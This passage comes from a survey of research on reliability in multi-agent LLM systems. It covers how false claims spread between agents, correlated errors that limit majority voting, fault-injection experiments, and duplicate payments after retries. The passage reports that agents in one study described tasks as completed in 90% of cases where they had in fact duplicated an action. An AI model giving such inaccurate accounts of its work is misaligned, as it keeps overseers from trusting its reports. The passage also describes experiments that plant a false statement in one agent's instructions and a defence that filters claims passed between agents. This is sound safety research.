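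(1 − δ)·s_i + (1 − s_i)·[1 − ∏(1 − β·s_j)],

where the product runs over the agents j that agent i reads. The first part is the chance that the agent already accepted the claim and has not dropped it. The second is the chance that it did not accept the claim before and at least one message has now persuaded it.

While few agents are misled, this equation is close to repeated multiplication by a matrix, as in REPA. This gives an early risk criterion, which is that the claim spreads if β·ρ is greater than δ. Here ρ is the spectral radius of the graph, which measures how strongly its connections feed back into one another. Its value is 4 for five agents that all read one another's messages and 2 for a hub that exchanges messages with four workers. With β = 0.2 and δ = 0.5, a false claim would spread in the first group, where β·ρ is 0.8, and fade in the second, where it is 0.4.

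Xie and colleagues describe the criterion as a heuristic. In a one-way chain, ρ is zero, so the criterion never predicts growth, yet a false claim can still pass down the chain to every agent. From real runs, the researchers estimated recovery rates between 0 and 0.025. Agents almost never dropped the claim once they had accepted it, so the criterion would classify almost any layout with feedback as dangerous.

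Xie and colleagues placed a plausible but false statement in the first agent's instructions and tracked it through six popular agent frameworks. In five of them, every agent ended up relying on the statement, even though some of the systems included an agent to review the work. In two frameworks with a central hub, a false statement introduced at the hub reached all agents. When it was introduced at a worker, it reached only 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other.

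### A defence at the message layer

Xie and colleagues also built a defence that leaves the agents and their connections unchanged. It intercepts each message, splits it into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It lets through claims that follow from the record and sends those that contradict it back to the sender for correction. For the many claims that do neither, the operator can choose to check all of them, check only those from influential agents, or pass them on with a warning.

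On average across all conditions, these three settings kept the false statement out of the final result in 94%, 93% and 89% of runs, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own messages. Some individual results were weaker, with a low of 58% for the lightest setting in one framework. Nearly all the protected runs also produced a usable result. Two competing defences blocked the false statement in more than three quarters of runs but gave a usable and correct result in only 11% and 16%, because they often stopped the work.

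The strictest setting used 2.7 times as many tokens per usable result as the lightest. When the layer could detect false claims but not block them, only 3% of runs stayed clean, about as few as with no defence.

### Agreement that starts from chance

All these models start with an identifiable error, but *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) shows how a group can settle on an arbitrary belief when no member began with a mistake or a preference.

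In Tanaka's model, agents choose a name for the same object, and no name is better than another. Each agent holds a probability for every name. Two agents meet at random, the speaker picks a name according to its probabilities, and the listener moves its own probabilities a fraction α of the way towards the name it hears. Suppose an assessment agent is equally inclined to call some damage "moderate" or "severe", and α is 0.2. After it hears "severe" once, its probability of saying "severe" rises from 50% to 60%. If it then says "severe", the next listener treats this as further evidence, although the first speaker chose at random. Tanaka calls this process memetic drift. It depends on agents hearing single choices. If they passed on their full probabilities instead, agents that all started with equal probabilities for each name would keep them.

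A small bias changes the odds. For two names, the probability that the favoured one wins is approximately

1/(1 + e^(−Γ)), with Γ = mNh/α,

where N is the number of agents, h is the strength of the bias and m is the number of choices in each message. With h = 0.01, α = 0.2 and one choice per message, the favoured name wins 60% of the time among eight agents and 99% of the time among a hundred. Small groups therefore agree largely by luck, while large groups reliably amplify whatever bias their members share. If that bias favours a wrong answer, adding agents makes the group more consistently wrong.

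Experiments with language models followed this pattern. In groups of eight GPT-4o agents, the winning name varied from run to run, but in groups of 800 the same name won consistently. With both GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, the number of exchanges needed for agreement grew roughly with the square of the group's size, as the model predicts. These results show that agreement alone is weak evidence that a group has reasoned its way to an answer. Because the agents were identical, paired at random and choosing between names with no right answer, the experiments do not measure how often groups drift when evidence is available.

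### The effect of topology

The clearest common finding from models that trace an inserted error is that its entry point matters. An error in a hub or a shared input reaches more agents than one at the edge of the network. A central position is also the best place for a check, because most paths pass through it. A hub can therefore spread errors or stop them, depending on whether it checks what it receives.

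A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) describes how a hub that checks for errors reduces failures when several agents each do one part of a task and any wrong part makes the whole task fail. Without a check, the theorem limits the task's failure rate to at most a single agent's failure rate multiplied by the number of agents. For example, if four agents each fail independently 10% of the time, the task fails 34% of the time, or 3.4 times as often as a single agent. If a hub catches three quarters of the errors, the task fails about 10% of the time.

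In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study led by Google researchers, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared agent layouts on six sets of tasks, using models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They report that errors were amplified 17.2 times when agents worked independently, 7.8 times when all agents messaged one another, 5.1 times in a hybrid layout and 4.4 times with a central coordinator. They use "decentralised" for the all-to-all layout, regardless of who owns the agents.

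These factors estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in each trace, rather than how much more often teams failed. The teams had at most four agents, so by the theorem they could not have failed 17 times as often as one agent. They actually failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often. Independent teams, for example, failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%. The independent teams' results also went into one output without any comparison or vote, so their high factor is weak evidence about systems that compare redundant agents' answers. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of coordination, the amplification factor had no significant relationship with performance.

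Central coordination gave the best results on financial analysis, where agents could research separate parts of a question, but did worse than all-to-all messaging on office tasks and on planning in the game Minecraft.

How readily each agent accepts a false claim can matter more than the network's topology. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that groups of very small models came to believe known falsehoods in every topology tested, because these models became more confident of any claim they discussed, true or false. Groups of twelve Llama agents ended with an average belief of 0.14 in false claims, while groups of agents using a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model ended at 0.73. Xie and colleagues found a similar difference between two frameworks with the same star topology. When they presented a false statement persuasively, it reached the final result in nearly all runs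 of one framework and in a third to a half of runs of the other.

### Limits in an open network

All these models need information that is hard to get when agents have different owners. REPA requires paired runs and access to every agent's inputs and outputs, but the insurer lacks that access for the repairer's agent. Xie and colleagues' criterion requires a complete map of who reads whose messages, and their defence must be installed on every path between agents. In an open network, agents join and leave. The repairer may consult a parts supplier the insurer has never heard of, and no one can install a filter between those two.

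Estimates also go out of date. If the repairer replaces its model, its old response factor no longer applies, and the insurer may not learn of the change. The models also use rates measured on errors that a researcher chose, whereas an adversary can look for the claims that other agents accept most readily.

Some failures have no initial error to trace. Reid and colleagues describe "shared-understanding drift", in which agents keep adapting to one another until the terms they share no longer mean what the agents' owners intended. For example, the insurer's and repairer's agents might gradually start using "authorised" for repairs that are merely likely to be approved. Tanaka's model comes closest to describing this process, but it assumes a fixed list of names and random meetings between identical agents.

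An insurer could still apply part of the method to its own agents. It could give them pairs of genuine and altered repair quotes, measure how much of each alteration reaches the payment decision, and put a check where the effect is largest. It would have to repeat the measurement whenever it changed a model or a prompt, and the result would not show how often the repairer's quotes are wrong.

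## Experiments on whether redundant models fail together

An insurer that doubts its assessment agent could run three agents and pay a claim only if at least two approve it, but this would help less if the agents tended to fail on the same claims. Since the 1980s, researchers have measured how often redundant components fail together, first in programs written by people and more recently in language models and the code they write.

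### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose each of three assessment agents gets 10% of claims wrong, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two agents are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028.

The vote cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%.

Now suppose that half of each agent's errors fall on claims that all three get wrong, perhaps because a clause in the policy is misleading. These claims make up 5% of the total, and the vote fails on every one. On the remaining 95%, each agent has an error rate of 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. If those errors are independent, the majority is wrong on

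0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.053² × 0.947 + 0.053³) ≈ 0.058

of all claims, or 5.8%. The vote still removes over 40% of the errors, but adding agents would achieve little more. Nine independent agents would produce a wrong majority on 0.09% of claims, while nine agents that share half their errors could not get below 5%.

This calculation treats any two wrong answers as a wrong majority, which is correct for a yes-or-no question such as whether the policy covers a claim. If the question is what a repair should cost, two wrong agents may name different prices, leaving no majority, and the harness can send the case to a person. The worst errors are therefore the ones that several agents make in the same way.

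Errors can coincide even when the components have no contact with one another. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, build on two models from the 1980s that explain why. In the first, by Eckhardt and Lee, some inputs are harder than others for everyone. If θ is the probability that a newly written program fails on a given input, two separately written programs both fail with probability

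E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is what the joint failure rate would be if programs failed independently. The variance is positive unless all inputs are equally hard, so joint failures are more common than they would be under independence. For example, if programs fail on half the inputs 2% of the time and on the other half 18% of the time, they fail 10% of the time on average, but two of them fail together on 1.64% of inputs instead of 1%.

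Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs from different development processes, which replaces the variance with a covariance. If the inputs that are hard for one process are easy for the other, two programs in the same example fail together on only 0.36% of inputs, less often than if they failed independently. Deliberate diversity is an attempt to achieve this.

### Students and coding agents as programmers

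In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

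The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, joint failures would have been expected on 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that compares the experiment with its recent repetition.

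Students at different universities made the same mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 0° or 180°, but other programs checked for only one of these.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification. They ran 23 models in five coding harnesses and asked each for three versions, one each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently.

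The researchers then simulated a majority vote for each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. Single programs failed 387 times on average and triples 131 times. 68% of triples never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

Much of the improvement in the average comes from a single bad program, which two better programs easily outvote. It failed 10,469 times, which accounts for 218 of the average 387 failures per program. The other 47 programs averaged 173. Voting helped much less with the most common shared fault. The published counts are consistent with 18 programs all failing on the same 419 inputs, so that any triple containing at least two of them failed there too. If all failures had been independent, the average triple would have failed about 0.3 times in a million inputs instead of 131.

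### Better than average but not better than the best

In July 2026, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues reported less favourable results for redundancy in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, using three kinds of prompt. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests and simulated votes among the rest. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 with three versions and 0.91 with five. These gains were only 43% and 44% of those expected if the programs had failed independently. No combination beat the strongest single model. The best pairing, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98.

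Ron and colleagues call redundancy a useful engineering strategy, whereas Nogueira and colleagues advise testing the strongest single model before paying for several. Their conclusions differ mainly because the studies use different baselines. Ron and colleagues compare the vote with the average program, and Nogueira and colleagues also found a gain on that comparison. Redundancy gained nothing over the best program in either study, since 27 of the 48 programs in the repetition never failed and no vote could improve on them.

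Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, compared with an average of 0.75 for the individual models. The vote beat eleven of the models but scored lower than the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 0.905.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) explains how a panel's vote can be less accurate than its best member. This happens when the weaker models tend to make the same errors and outvote the strongest one on questions it gets right. Kohli had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The panel matched its best member on one dataset and did 6.5 points worse on a second.

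| Study | Measure | Average single | Majority vote | Best single |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron and colleagues | failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 | 0 |
| Nogueira and colleagues | reliability, five versions | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Manrique and colleagues | accuracy, 15 models | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Kohli, first dataset | accuracy, nine models | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The right baseline depends on whether the operator can identify the best component in advance. The 200 acceptance tests are not enough for this. A program that fails on 419 of a million inputs passes all 200 tests 92% of the time, and even the worst program in the repetition had a 12% chance of passing. An operator with no better test is choosing almost at random, and a vote protects against an unlucky choice. But with a few hundred graded cases, an operator can often find the best model. On the legal questions, for example,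 Gemini 3.1 Pro was significantly more accurate than each of the other 14 models.

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of every pair of models on each of two public leaderboards. They counted how often two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer. On the leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong option at random. On the other, with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

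Random choice is a low baseline, because a well-written test includes wrong options that tempt anyone who half understands the question. The agreement therefore does not prove that models share a defect from their training. The cause doesn't matter in a vote, though, because two models that choose the same wrong option outvote a third that does not. On the legal questions, the models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

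Kohli expresses the overlap as a number of effective votes. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, they carry as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 2.6 votes. A more sophisticated way of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

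Part of this deficit may come from the test material. Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many items on which those people disagreed. On such items, an answer marked wrong may match a reasonable minority view. The figure of two effective votes comes from a panel judging contested sentences, and panels that check arithmetic or policy dates might do better.

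Average correlation can also hide questions that every model gets wrong, which no vote or other method of choosing among their answers can correct. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%) that all 67 models failed, about two and a half times the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Chen also proves that for three or more models, these pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them fail together, so operators have to measure that rate directly.

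When the models chose from a list of options, at least one of them was right on each of 79 graduate-level science questions. When they had to write their own answers to the same questions, all of them failed on ten. Some of the correct multiple-choice answers were probably lucky guesses, so multiple-choice tests may make a group of agents that write free text look safer than it is.

### Different developers, languages and prompts

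Nogueira and colleagues compared varying the model, the programming language and the prompt as ways to make redundant programs fail differently. When three programs came from the same model, voting achieved 27% of the gain possible if failures were independent, compared with 44% when they came from at least two models. Mixing languages raised the share from 37% to 44%, and mixing prompts raised it from 41% to 44%. A prompt that explicitly asked for unconventional solutions made little difference to where the programs failed.

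Programs that look different can contain the same mistake. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed tests in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They used totals, such as the size of a grid, and did not account for how its values were arranged. In the repetition of the 1986 experiment, the main shared fault also appeared in all three languages.

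Models from different developers have less correlated errors, but the benefit can be small. On the smaller leaderboard, Kim, Garg and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only about two percentage points. Accuracy had a larger effect. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, that agreement was about 13 points higher. This suggests that the most accurate models, which an operator would most want to combine, also make the most similar mistakes.

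Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in code, where stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. However, Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the wrong answers two models gave when both failed, while Nogueira and colleagues checked whether programs failed on the same tests. It is therefore still unsettled how better models affect redundancy, particularly as neither study included the strongest models of late 2026.

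Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why lower correlation may bring little improvement. Suppose two models check a claim, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each accepts it if it is false. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, both accept a false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁))·√(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each have an error rate of 20% and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they both accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one model with one that errs 10% of the time lowers it to 6.3%. In this example, a more accurate second model helps more than one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's.

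Their measurements on 15 open models are consistent with this. They trained simple classifiers to read from a model's internal activations whether it treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, yet the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

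Diversity is more useful when the models are about equally good. Chen tried all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models and found that, on average, a majority vote did worse than the group's best member, with a gap of ten points on the harder questions. But when Chen combined only models of similar accuracy, the mixed group beat repeated answers from the best single model by 2.7 points on average. On mathematics the advantage was two points and not statistically significant.

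Diverse models are also less likely to agree on a wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compares groups selected for diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. The reduction was largest on the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam, where for every 100 questions they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers, but also gave 1.2 fewer correct answers and left 5.5 more questions without an answer. This may well be a good trade for an insurer that can refer undecided claims to a person.

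### The part played by the specification

Redundant components usually work from the same instructions, so a gap in the instructions can mislead all of them. For example, three assessment agents that are not told the date format could agree that 03-07-2026 means 7 March when it means 3 July. Several of the hardest legal questions had defects of this kind. One that all 15 models got wrong was about an official resolution they had not been given, and another had an answer option that gave the same percentage as "thirty" in words and 10 in figures.

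However, ambiguity does not explain most of the shared faults in the programming experiments. Knight and Leveson used a specification that an earlier experiment had helped to correct, and they attribute none of the common faults to the specification. Ron and colleagues write in their summary that most errors stem from weaknesses in the specification, but in their analysis they find real ambiguity in only two of the 15 launch conditions, both concerning angles.

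The most common fault in the repeated experiment was a mistake in geometry. Two conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a triangle with an obtuse angle, a smaller circle can contain them. The contest problems that Nogueira and colleagues used were also precise and had a single correct behaviour, but the programs still failed together. Clearer instructions would remove one source of shared error but would not make the task itself less difficult.

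Nobody seems to have measured how much the common specification contributes to shared failures, and Shape of Code reports finding no published study of it. A direct test would give some programmers or agents a separately written specification of the same task and compare how often they fail together. Until someone runs this test, operators can at least treat disagreement between agents as a warning. If two agents read a date differently, the form probably needs a clearer date field.

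### Useful engineering or false assurance

Redundancy can be worthwhile even if versions do not fail independently. Voting cut average failures by two thirds in the repeated experiment, and coding agents make additional versions easy to produce. Redundancy also protects against a component that is much worse than its tests suggested. Almeida and colleagues studied pairs of generated programs in which the system fails only if both programs fail. They also found that combining programs could improve reliability, especially when the programs came from different sources, though the gain depended on the language and the generation settings.

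A system can also use two components to detect errors without deciding which one is right. Knight and Leveson describe two examples from the 1980s. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by too much, because the aircraft could still land safely without it. Swedish railways turned signals red when two control programs disagreed. This approach works whenever there is a safe fallback, such as sending an insurance claim to a person. It misses only the errors that both components make in the same way.

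Redundancy gives false assurance when people calculate its benefit as if failures were independent. Suppose two programs each fail once in 10,000 inputs. If their failures are independent, they fail together once in 100 million inputs. If they share a fault that causes a tenth of each program's failures, they fail together once in 100,000 inputs, a thousand times as often. Confirming the rate of one in 100 million by experiment would take hundreds of millions of tests. For this reason, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical systems need. They also argue that arguments from general principles are too weak to replace experiments.

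People can also use agreement as a substitute for checking. Some early advocates of N-version programming proposed accepting any test output on which two programs agreed, so that testers wouldn't have to work out the correct answer. They also proposed accepting less reliable individual versions. Such a test can't detect a fault that makes both programs give the same wrong output. In Kohli's first dataset, all nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of them, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right on 99.99%.

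Knight and Leveson advised against relying on N-version programming in systems where failure could endanger lives until there was more evidence, but they did not reject it. They suggested that using more versions might still achieve the required reliability if the calculation included joint failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of the technique's advocates of misrepresenting the study.

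An insurer could make that calculation for its own agents by running them on several hundred settled claims and counting the claims that every agent gets wrong. But it may not know which model the repairer's agent uses. If both companies use the same one, the repairer's confirmation of the insurer's assessment is much weaker evidence than it appears.

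## Experiments that inject faults into messages and tools

Three independent assessment agents are of little use if the repairer's quote never reaches them or the payment tool stops responding after they agree. Such faults are often too rare and too dependent on timing to study by waiting for them, so researchers cause them deliberately. Researchers can also make a fair comparison by running the same task with and without the fault while keeping everything else the same.

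### From hardware tests to chaos engineering

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, trace fault injection to hardware tests in which engineers changed values in a computer's memory and processor to imitate failing components. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) applies this method to agents. The researchers flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight of a model and left the harness and tools intact. The damaged weight stayed in place for the whole run, so every later model call used it.

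Later tools dropped, delayed or duplicated network traffic, or interrupted messages between services. Injecting faults into a live service is called chaos engineering. Engineers state a hypothesis about what the service can withstand, cause a controlled fault and observe the effect. Netflix's ChaosMonkey, for example, randomly shuts down servers to check that the system starts new ones automatically. According to *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018), a main advantage is that engineers don't have to build a realistic copy of the service first.

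An insurer cannot shut down the repairer's agent for such a test, but it can simulate an outage by blocking the repairer's messages when they arrive. The agent experiments described below used test tasks rather than live customer work.

### One injected fault, step by step

Zhou and colleagues built an interceptor, a program that can change a message after one agent sends it and before the next agent reads it. One of their runs used a task set in an online forum.

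1. A worker agent collected evidence and sent it to a verifier agent.
2. The interceptor removed three required pieces of evidence but left the message in a valid format.
3. The test software compared the original message with the delivered one to confirm that the fault had taken effect.
4. The verifier accepted the incomplete message, although it should have rejected it.
5. The run continued without any warning and ended in failure.

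In the matching run without a fault, messages passed through the same interceptor unchanged, so the interceptor itself could not explain a difference.

The final answer in the faulty run was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the task also required the delivered evidence to support the answer. This failure would matter to an insurer that has to justify its decisions, but not to someone who only wanted the answer.

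### Lost, late and incomplete messages

Zhou and colleagues carried out more than 29,000 runs in total on 100 tasks covering online shopping, website administration, forum questions, software repair and office work. They used three topologies and three model configurations: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. They injected faults into requests for work, tool results and the handoff of evidence. These faults made messages disappear, miss a deadline, or arrive with altered, outdated or missing content.

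In the main analysis, 15,882 faults took effect, and 80.2% of the runs with these faults failed. For 8,335 of the failures, the records were complete enough to show whether anything had raised an alarm. In 20.7% of these, nothing had.

The share of failures that were silent depended heavily on the type of fault. It was 76.2% when part of a message was missing, 26.3% when content was altered, 10.0% when messages were outdated, 2.3% when a request for work never arrived, and zero when evidence was late or absent. A missing message is as noticeable as a crash, but an agent that receives half a message often carries on. The project page *agentchaos sdk* (2026) similarly reports that when faults were injected into models' replies, truncated and empty replies spread silently and did more harm than faults that looked more severe.

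### A second route to the same evidence

Under these faults, the flat topology kept a success rate of 53.0%, compared with 3.3% for the sequential topology and 3.2% for the hierarchical one.

In the sequential topology, a planner instructed a worker, the worker sent its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier passed it to an agent that made the decision. In the hierarchical topology, a supervisor did the jobs of the planner, the verifier and the deciding agent. The flat topology added a direct line to the sequential chain, which gave the deciding agent a copy of the worker's evidence made before the interceptor could change it.

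The benefit came from this second route. When the evidence sent to the verifier disappeared, the flat topology succeeded about 66.5 percentage points more often than the other two. When the evidence was altered, the advantage was about 42 points. But when the fault hit an earlier message, the advantage was less than one point, because both routes depended on the same damaged information. Five of the six types of fault in the main experiment affected the evidence handoff, where the second route helps most. The overall gap would probably have been smaller if the faults had been distributed evenly along the workflow.

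Names such as "flat" and "hierarchical" are a poor guide to fault tolerance. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* tested different structures by inserting mistakes into agents' own answers. The hierarchical structure was the most resilient, with a 5.5% drop in performance, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% for two other structures. In the hierarchical structure, one agent directed two others, which also exchanged messages with each other.

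Zhou and colleagues also compared the benefits of changing the topology and changing the model, using 1,408 faulty cases that had run in every combination. Switching to the flat topology rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failures, while switching models rescued only 0.2% to 4.5%. This makes sense, since even a very capable model cannot use evidence it never received. However, none of the three models was among the strongest of 2026, and a stronger one might more often notice that evidence was missing and ask for it again, if the harness let it.

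Reading a site again can also provide a second route for lost information. In the administration tasks, the worker read web pages repeatedly. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 sequential and hierarchical runs in which one of these readings was lost. In 82 of them, the worker later received another table from the site, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The other 28 all failed. In another 110 matching runs, the loss came after the worker had finished reading, and all of them failed.

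The extra route barely reduced silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of sequential runs and 16.6% of flat ones. Because the flat topology had far fewer failures of other kinds, silent failures made up more than half of its failures.

Zhou and colleagues then tested two protections on a smaller set of runs. The first resent missing messages and ignored duplicates, and the second checked that the evidence was complete and fetched it again if not. Of 106 failures, the first protection rescued 72 and the second rescued the other 34, with no overlap. Together, they rescued all 18 sequential runs when only the first handoff was damaged, but none when the fault also damaged the evidence that the system fetched again. The flat topology still worked in that second case, but failed when the fault also reached its second route.

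Asking the repairer's agent to repeat a garbled quote helps the insurer only if whatever garbled it has stopped. A photograph sent directly by the policyholder is a better second source because it does not pass through the repairer's system.

### Broken tools and larger models

Faults can also be injected into tools, as Gupta (2025) did in *ReliabilityBench* with single agents that handled scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping. Across 1,280 runs with two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, Gupta compared ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and acting, with Reflexion, which also has the agent reflect on its failures.

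The faults reduced success by 7.5% for ReAct and 10.0% for Reflexion. ReAct agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion agents from 35 of 52. Gupta concludes that simpler agents cope better with stress, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. Chance could also easily explain the finding that rate limits, which restrict how often an agent may use a tool, were the most harmful fault. Agents succeeded in 93.75% of runs with rate limits and 98.75% of runs with timeouts, a difference of four runs in 80.

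*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger drop. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The study covered two open models, three agent frameworks and 25 tasks in 1,350 runs. Under faults, the average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from how long the faults lasted. Half of the faults Gupta injected were timeouts and rate limits that an agent could get past by retrying later. In the study by Iannillo and colleagues, over 99% of the faults that occurred were permanent, so the tool stayed broken however often the agent called it. The studies also measured different things, since Gupta counted successful runs and Iannillo and colleagues had a language model grade the quality of the work.

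The experiment found no evidence that larger models tolerate faults better, though it compared only two models from one family. The 120-billion-parameter model kept no larger a share of its normal score under faults than the 20-billion-parameter model, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage for either. The larger model completed 91.1% of tasks and the smaller one 95.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The larger model also encountered more faults per run (4.6 compared with 3.9).

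A high score did not always mean the agent had dealt with the fault. In one run, an agent with a unit-conversion tool did every conversion from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task, but 1.2 for its use of tools. If a price database were down, an insurer would not want an agent to estimate a repair price from memory.

An agent can fail a run without having ignored a warning. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used faults such as a booking tool that reports success without changing the booking. An agent might then tell the customer that the flight has been changed, but it would be ignoring a warning only if it had already seen the unchanged booking. In 44 of 1,191 faulty runs, the agent relied on the false information and contrary evidence also appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the affected information in only 17 of these runs.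 In the other 27, the agent could be faulted for not checking, but not for disregarding what it had seen.

### Paying twice

Retrying a request after a temporary fault can do harm if the first attempt worked. Suppose the insurer's claims agent asks the bank to pay the repairer $4,000, and the connection fails before the bank's confirmation arrives. If the agent gives up, the repairer may never be paid, but if it sends the request again, the repairer may get $8,000. An idempotence key prevents the double payment only if the second request carries the same key, and an agent that writes the request anew may attach a different one.

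The same thing can happen when a harness restores a checkpoint. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. The agent made a successful payment but crashed at a later step, and the harness returned it to a point before the payment. With no record of having paid, the agent paid again under a new reference number. This happened in all ten trials with a checkpoint and in none of the ten without one. The test was small and used one model, but Zheng and colleagues also found user reports of repeated tool actions and similar problems in twelve agent frameworks.

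A careful agent can often avoid a duplicate payment by checking the account before it pays again. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested this with nine models on the LIMBO benchmark. When the action had succeeded and only the confirmation was missing, six frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, repeated the action in 0.5% of cases, while two weaker models did so in 18%. A better model helps in this case because the agent can find out whether the action succeeded.

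Checking whether a request went through fails if the request is still on its way. Li proves that no strategy based only on checking can then be safe without a known limit on the delay. Suppose a payment request has timed out and no payment appears in the account. Either the request is lost, or it is slow and will go through later. Until it does, every check gives the same result in both cases. An agent that is certain to complete the payment when the request is lost must eventually send it again. It will also resend a slow request if the original takes long enough, and the repairer will be paid twice.

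If the bank guarantees a maximum delay, the agent can wait that long and then check. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a two-minute wait led to every action happening exactly once in 99% of cases. Li then used delays of between 40 seconds and two hours:

| Method | Every action happened exactly once | Average simulated time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes before checking | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
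| Wait 1 hour before checking | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Services accept idempotence keys | 92% | 0.9 minutes |
| Software also attaches the keys | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The duplicates occurred when the first request had no key or the agent changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1". A harness can prevent this by storing one key for each intended action and using it in place of any key the model writes. But the receiving company's system has to accept keys, and an insurer cannot add that feature to it.

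Two of Li's other results show that safeguards can backfire. When the harness automatically resent failed requests without informing the model, the share of cases with every action done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Agents also duplicated fewer actions when they had no way to check (13%) than when they had one (28% to 31%), because without a check they usually asked a human operator. The agents' final reports were little help, since they described the task as completed in 90% of the cases with a duplicate.

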